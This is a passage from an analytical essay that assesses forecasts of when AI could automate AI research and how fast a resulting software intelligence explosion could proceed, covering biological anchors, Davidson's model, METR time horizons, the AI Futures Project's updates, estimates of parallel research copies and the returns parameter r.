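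Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the gap could have closed. Two later sets of results suggest that it hasn't. In a November update to METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that abilities of this kind are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

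Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which ranges from graphic design to planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newest models still did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Only some of this work is research, but like research, it involves both gathering context and deciding what matters.

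The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna, another OpenAI model, after fairly vague instructions. This is close to the work that Lambert considers hardest to automate. However, Luna is a smaller model, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention Sol's contribution. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work people corrected or how good the result was by the standards of a human team. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

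How much the missing judgement matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that great new ideas are years apart, and that progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents good at scored problems could already do much of the work, with people making a few decisions. AI as Normal Technology argues that such agents will bring quick gains in efficiency but not an intelligence explosion, because progress across the board needs open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

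The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests a way to train better judgement. The AI reviewers rejected the agents' papers and gave many of the right reasons, so a company might train models on open-ended research using AI reviews as the score. That would be far cheaper than waiting for human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues could test whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad by giving them the human-written papers, with the authors' names removed, and checking whether those get better reviews.

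## Estimating the remaining distance from training compute and trends

Tests of current agents show which research skills AI still lacks, but not how long companies will take to develop them. To estimate that, some forecasters calculate how much training compute human-level AI would take and when a company could afford it. Others extrapolate a trend in AI capabilities to the level they think research requires. Both methods have produced forecasts old enough to check.

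### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast from training compute is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". It estimates when people will build AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require AI about as intelligent as a person. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She lowered the training estimate over time to allow for better algorithms. Her forecast was the date when a company could afford that much compute.

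GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how much more compute AI would need, so Cotra averaged several very different guesses. In some, AI had to learn tasks that last seconds, and in others, tasks that last weeks or years, which take more compute to learn because each practice attempt is longer. Another guess was the total computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolutionary history. The resulting median date was about 2053.

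Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more compute and roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. But she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which she expected to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the real figure was about 3.

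Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She used a slower rate in her model because researchers can probably improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general intelligence. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while plenty remained for the most advanced models.

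A mistake in a growth rate compounds. Over ten years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 370,000, while growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by 20 billion. An error that size matters more than most disagreements about the brain. The retrospective finds that the stranger anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only the most plausible anchor, which is based on a human brain learning tasks that last hours or days, barely changes the estimate. It is hard to say whether the anchors cancelled out by design or by luck.

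The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has arrived. Reasoning models come closest, because they use extra compute to answer, which a forecast of training compute leaves out.

### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, added a feedback loop to Cotra's method. In his model, AI that can do part of the research work helps people finish the rest sooner. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

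The model requires an estimate of the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson measured this gap as how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the economy's cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them, with each task weighted by its economic value. His central guess was 10,000 times.

The number of years needed to close a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute. The table lists the years for three gaps, without any speed-up from AI. The last column is for a company that keeps the same chips and improves only its software.

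| Gap in effective compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth (Cotra's assumption) | Years at 10.7-fold growth (measured) | Years at 3-fold growth (software only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 12.6 |

The measured growth rate is itself uncertain. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, combines a doubling of the world's AI computing capacity every seven months with a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every eight. Together they double effective compute every 3.7 months, so closing a 10,000-fold gap would take 4.1 years. But the study behind the eight-month figure gives a range of 5 to 14 months, so closing the gap could take from 3.2 to 5.2 years.

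AI already does a good deal of the work in AI research, so the distance left to automating it fully is probably smaller than Davidson's full gap. If AI also makes progress twice as fast on average, each figure in the table halves. But companies can't keep multiplying their spending for long. If the gap is a factor of a million and compute stops growing after four years, crossing it takes about eight years instead of 5.8.

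In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a median date of 2030. A rough calculation shows why the date became so much earlier. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases by a factor of about 6 trillion from 2020 to 2043. At 10.7-fold a year, the same increase takes a little over 12 years and is complete by 2032.

A date of 2030 fits what forecasters now expect. The retrospective treats this as encouraging, but it is weak support because today's forecasters could be wrong too. The data have tested only the growth rates. Nobody can check Cotra's or Davidson's estimates of the compute required until someone builds the AI.

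### Time horizons and the top of the scale

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do, so they need no theory of the brain. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives agents the same tasks. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, roughly like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours, β is about 0.83, and the agent would complete a 160-hour task about 13% of the time.

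Clark gives these 50% horizons for the leading models of each year:

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent analysis from early 2026, put the recent figure at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been multiplying the compute they used for reinforcement learning, which gets harder as it becomes a larger share of the total. The slowdown had not appeared by November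 2026, when METR found that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, as Newsroom America reports.

The exact horizons of recent models are much less certain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could set an upper limit.

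METR had tried to prevent this by releasing a larger task set in January (METR, 2026). It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them took people eight hours or longer, up from 14. Within weeks the new set was nearly too easy again. Cotra, who now works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Long tasks are also expensive to time, so METR more often has to guess how long people would need.

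With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July, the best anyone could say was that leading models often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, along with some that test judgement.

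These problems affect the trend less than the individual values. LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would appear to grow too slowly.

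A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast by about five months at one doubling every four months. Wiblin points out that METR times people who have never seen the code before, and that someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would delay the forecast by only 13 months.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizons of GPT-4 and o1 span most of the easier range, so later models have kept up the pace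 of growth where longer tasks are substantially harder.

### How long a horizon does research need?

We can use the trend to predict when research-level AI will arrive only if we know what time horizon such AI requires. If horizons double every four months, they will take 15 months to grow from 12 hours to a working month (160 hours), and three years to grow from 12 hours to three working years. The choice of target horizon affects the predicted date much more than errors in measuring today's models do.

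Cotra doubts that very long horizons mean much. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, while a year-long project usually consists of many smaller tasks. In the extreme case, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it, and measured horizons would rise sharply. She doesn't think this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

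Her argument suggests that one or two months of work may be a more sensible target for programming than several years. Research is harder to divide. The agents that wrote the rejected NeurIPS papers could do each piece of the engineering, but they chose the wrong pieces and misread the results, and running more copies of them would not have fixed that.

Reliability is another reason for caution. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, of the tasks at its 50% horizon, an agent always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A company can retry the tasks that an agent sometimes completes, but it still needs people for the ones that always fail.

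### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model combines the trend with the compute method. Its inputs include the growth of compute and of companies' research staff, the time-horizon trend, and guesses about what full automation requires. The model estimates the effective compute required for an automated coder from the time horizon such a coder would need, then simulates how fast effective compute grows. In the simulation, software progress speeds up as AI takes over more coding, which brings the remaining milestones closer.

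The model treats research taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments. If the best researcher's taste is worth four times the median researcher's, then AI that matches the best researcher learns four times as much as the median researcher from the same chips. Another input is how fast AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3. Lifland was responding to an unpublished test by P-Zero Research. In its early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste, though only on problems with checkable answers.

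In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The change in doubling time probably mattered more. With ten doublings to go, it brings the date forward by 15 months, while the lower target removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

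In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons than before because they worried that full automation of coding might not correspond to any finite horizon. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.

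Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these guesses, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The weakest input is present-day uplift, for which two reasonable sources give very different values. Anthropic's staff survey in April put it at 4, which moves the date to September 2027 if the other guesses stay the same. An experiment by METR put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, more than two and a half years later than the survey's figure does.

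The team also tried extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is less impressive because the inputs were mostly guesses by the same few people, not measurements, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, the third modeller, thought the model's forecast was too certain and reduced its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

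Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecast much more. In August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given research-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all of them expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. That implies an automated coder by 2027 too. The new estimates came from several methods:

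| Method | Date for research-level AI |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the speed-up estimated for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift in software research for each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
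| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. The forecasters concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance.

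The February 2027 date is the least convincing. The team got it by discarding every simulation that didn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November, which left only a small and unusual group. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with how badly agents have chosen and interpreted experiments in tests, though the tests mostly used earlier models. The date also moved later when the team required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

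The other methods are less strange, but most rely on the same estimate by METR or on Anthropic's own figures, so they will all be wrong if progress at Anthropic is slower than it looks. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the August model would have much less to explain. Outsiders can't judge which figure is more likely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

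### How the forecasts have done

Cotra has twice underestimated AI for much the same reason. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would be enough to reach her prediction. In March, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

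The cause was her choice of trend. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the old seven-month doubling time gives a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026, while a four-month doubling time gives nearly 50. Cotra had noticed that progress might have sped up, but she adjusted only slightly for it. In 2020 she had likewise started from a measured rate of algorithmic progress and adjusted it downwards. An extrapolation that averages over a change of pace can be badly wrong within a year, but fitting only the newest models leaves few data points and a lot of noise.

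In the same period, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. She briefly thought this too high, then returned to it after Opus 4.6. It hadn't happened by early December, which was the more likely outcome under her forecast.

Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the trend. In autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he extrapolated METR's data to a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but models had reached roughly that level by summer 2026. His main forecast, however, was a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Anthropic had predicted such AI for late 2026 or early 2027 and described it as more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

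Greenblatt's 6% can't be scored yet, since he allows until July 2027 before calling Anthropic's prediction false. He worked backwards from Anthropic's date and concluded that AI would have to do virtually all of a company's research engineering by December 2026 and virtually all its research by February 2027. This timeline looks less far-fetched than it did. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That capability is close to what Anthropic described. Anthropic's date may be too early by a year or so, whereas Greenblatt's trend suggested a longer delay.

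One result is limited evidence of who forecasts better. Greenblatt gave a 94% chance that powerful AI wouldn't arrive in time, and he assumes Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%. On those numbers, if it doesn't arrive in time, the result favours Greenblatt by less than two to one, and if it does, the result favours Anthropic by more than eight to one.

AI 2027 has a longer record because it made dated predictions about many things. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. By November the same team calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true if AI at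 a given level of ability helps research more than the scenario assumed. But the team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so comparisons of this kind depend a good deal on the starting point.

The team pushed its forecasts back in December 2025, then brought them forward in April, August and November. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a median date that moves by a year or more between updates is weak evidence by itself. The model's advantage is that anyone can see which assumption changed. Its August version failed on the speed-up from AI, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they haven't established why.

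Jack Clark forecasts at least a 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028. He based this on many tests rather than one trend. On SWE-bench, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. Combining tests makes his forecast less vulnerable to flaws in any one of them, but a program can check the answers to nearly all of them. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its performance on checkable work, the tests will all overstate progress towards automating research.

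Of Clark's tests, PostTrainBench is the most relevant and had the least impressive result. In it, agents post-train small models, and by April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by professional researchers. Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but bets that it can improve itself without them. He also predicted that within a year or two a model would train its own successor from start to finish, probably beginning with a small one. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna doesn't meet that prediction because it covered only post-training. A complete run that outsiders could inspect would test his forecast well before 2028.

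## How many automated researchers could run, and whether their progress would compound

A company that has just trained research-level AI already has the chips to run a great many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word), and generating text takes about two. So the chips that trained a model on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens in the time the training took.

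### Half a million copies

If the training used 15 trillion tokens and lasted 90 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. That is enough for about 580,000 copies working day and night, if each writes ten tokens a second. Forethought gave a similar figure in its March 2025 report, hundreds of thousands, and expected many millions within a few years.

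A bigger model needs more chips to run, but it also took more chips to train, so its size doesn't affect how many copies the company can run. That number depends on how much text the company trained on per day. Companies usually increase a model's size and its data together, so ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the data and only 3.2 times as many copies. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would be about 170 times as many as in this example. Most of that increase would have to come from software that reduces the compute each copy needs, or from using far more chips than one training run does.

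Long reasoning could greatly reduce the effective workforce. Forethought warns that the first AI to match human experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. At a thousand to one, 580,000 copies would do the work of 580 people. This handicap would not last, because better software also reduces the compute needed to run models. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, so a thousandfold improvement would take five years. If automated research shortened the doubling time to a month or two, which is Forethought's rough guess, the same improvement would take ten to twenty months.

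The calculation also counts only arithmetic. For every token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and store a record of what each copy has read so far. A chip can serve many copies with each fetch, but an agent in the middle of a long research project has a large record, which leaves room for fewer copies. Finally, the company needs chips for its customers, its experiments and the next training run. If it gives a fifth of its chips to automated researchers, the number of copies falls from 580,000 to 116,000, before any allowance for memory or long reasoning.

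These numbers can be used to check forecasters' definitions of research-level AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 30 copies per researcher, each running at 30 times human speed. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that equals 900,000 copies at ordinary speed. If ordinary speed is ten tokens a second, all the chips in the example could run only about two thirds of them. AI 2027 requires a workforce of the same size on 5% of the company's compute, so the company would need about 31 times as many chips as in the example, or models that use much less compute. The first AI that can do a researcher's whole job may fall well short of both definitions, and some of the speed-up that forecasters attribute to its arrival would come only after it needed less compute to run.

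### Why copies are worth less than colleagues

If a manufacturer doubles its workers, machines and materials, it can make at least twice as much by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research doesn't work this way, because the extra researchers may repeat each other's discoveries. Naam also warned of this.

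Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some work also has to happen in order. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each experiment has steps that must wait for earlier ones.

Copies have advantages too, since they start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and experiment records without years of education. A company could also train them to think differently from one another. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, followed by a limit that the company can raise only by inventing better ways to divide and combine work.

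Forethought's model discounts the labour of researchers working in parallel. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies useful labour by 30^0.6, or about 7.7, while making each researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies it by the full 30. The model then takes the square root of both figures because experiments also need compute. The extra researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together, they make it about 15 times as fast.

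On these assumptions, a company should prefer faster copies to more copies. A 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress 30 times as fast if it came entirely from faster copies, compared with 7.7 times if it came entirely from more copies. But a model writes its tokens one after another, which limits how much extra chips can speed up a single copy.

Trammell thinks even this discount is too generous, because it sets no limit on how fast a big enough workforce could make progress. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements.

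### When progress compounds

A large workforce gives a company one jump in speed. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

If one doubling of research gives r doublings of efficiency, one doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of research. Cumulative research therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But if AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, the company also has twice the labour for each new doubling. The time needed changes by a factor of

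2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is below 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days and r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 435 days | Never |
| 1 | The same | 30 days | Never |
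| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | 9 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 11 hours | Under 3 months |

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. With r at 0.7, efficiency grows about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with how much the capacity of leading AI systems now grows in a year from software and hardware together.

The formula assumes that doubling the labour doubles the speed of research. In Forethought's later model, which discounts for parallel work and limited compute, doubling the labour makes research only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. The formula becomes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)). At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%, and at 0.7 it takes 109% as long instead of 135%. The threshold for acceleration is still an r of 1, but progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually.

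Trammell adds that for an explosion, even if r is above 1, the tools for dividing and coordinating research have to improve fast enough for a growing workforce to be useful. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one such tool. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual calculation is right. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but the pace doesn't keep rising.

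Ord's objection that each trip round the loop takes time applies to the infinities in the last column. The loop can reach infinity in a finite time only if the trips shrink towards zero quickly enough. Trips of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, but the total for trips of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on grows without limit.

For this reason, a rising growth rate doesn't show that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but would never become infinite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than growth that would become infinite by a particular date.

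He also points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence, since it shows how a company could run more and more copies of the same AI. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its research to make each copy smarter. But unlimited efficiency might not make AI good at work that nobody can score reliably.

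### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought collected these central estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for making the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
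| Programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which is a very loose measure of growth in research.

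Small errors can move an estimate across the threshold. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and the research workforce every 12.6 months, r is 1.4. If the workforce really doubled every 8 months, r is 0.9. The workforce is hard to measure that accurately because fields borrow from each other. The residual connections in today's language models came from image recognition, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible for the progress.

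None of these estimates describes AI research on a fixed stock of chips, which is what a software intelligence explosion requires. Forethought's later report therefore starts from image recognition and makes a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
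| Better post-training and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers, with new easy discoveries to make on them | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before research-level AI arrives | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on all of them. For example, Forethought doubled r in the first adjustment after one kind of evidence suggested a factor of 1.7 and another suggested 2.5. The lower factor would make the final r 1.02, and the higher one would make it 1.5. Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1 at the start. This range is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it is so wide that the true value remains largely unknown.

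The adjustment for bigger computers is one of the largest. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, but the study Cotra relied on, which held performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues cite later research on language models that found efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that companies may have found methods that suit bigger computers because they kept buying bigger computers, and might look for different methods if their supply of chips stopped growing.

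Experiments could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. This would show how many agents can work together before they mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then let one group continue for longer to see how quickly ideas run out. They need to measure the two effects separately because past data mix them. Still, results from a small model might not apply to leading models.

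### How much progress would fit into a year

Forethought used its estimate of r in a simulation that starts when research-level AI arrives. It kept the number of chips fixed and drew the other inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
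| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and hardware the other half, so three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. Forethought found a 57% chance of fitting at least three years of overall progress into one year, and an 18% chance of fitting in at least ten years. The chances of fitting that much progress into four months were 41% and 12%. By a rough calculation, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

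The initial speed-up alone, without any further acceleration, would give almost the same one-year results. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software progress at six times its old pace, and Forethought's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least that. Fitting ten years into one requires 20 times the old pace, which has a 17% chance. The feedback loop matters more for short bursts. Fitting three years into four months requires 18 times the old pace, which the initial speed-up reaches 21% of the time, about half as often as the full simulation does.

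The initial speed-up is therefore a better place than r to start challenging the one-year forecast. Forethought's evidence for the size of that speed-up is mainly small surveys of researchers, with estimates from 10 to 28, and the formula that gives 15. Forethought chose a lower middle value, 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

The result also depends on the share of progress assumed to come from software. If that share is two thirds, as Redwood Research guesses, three years of overall progress requires only 4.5 years' worth of software improvements. The chance that the initial speed-up alone is enough then rises from 60% to 71%.

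### The limits of better software

To allow for physical limits, Forethought's model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until r reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating after about a sixth of the possible improvement. It can continue for a long time after that, but at a falling pace.

Forethought estimated how far away the limit is by comparing AI with people. It assumed that training research-level AI would take 10^28 operations, while a human brain does about 10^24 during a lifetime of learning. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learns as efficiently as a person, though the estimate ranges from 100 to a million times.

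People aren't the most efficient learners either. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, by Forethought's rough count, takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. By the rules that work for language models, a brain that size should see far more data. An expert also spends much of her life learning things unrelated to her job, from teachers and books that could be better. Her brain's signals are slow, and it can't copy what it has learned directly into another brain. Forethought guessed a factor for each of these limitations and multiplied them, then cut the highest result from 10^14 to 10^10 because some of the factors might overlap. It estimated the total room for improvement at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

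This is the weakest part of the model. Multiplying seven uncertain factors can easily give an enormous number, and no one has seen gains of this size. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Even Forethought's low estimate, a factor of a million, is more than a thousand times larger. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion could continue beyond one order of magnitude of software progress.

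Ord gives other reasons why progress might stop early. The best possible neural network could be much worse than the best possible AI, or AI could lack the data it needs to learn some skills. But a low limit could still allow a year of fast progress. Forethought's low estimate of the limit leaves room for six years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, which is about as much as Patel's forecast requires.

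### Whether the loop already sustains itself

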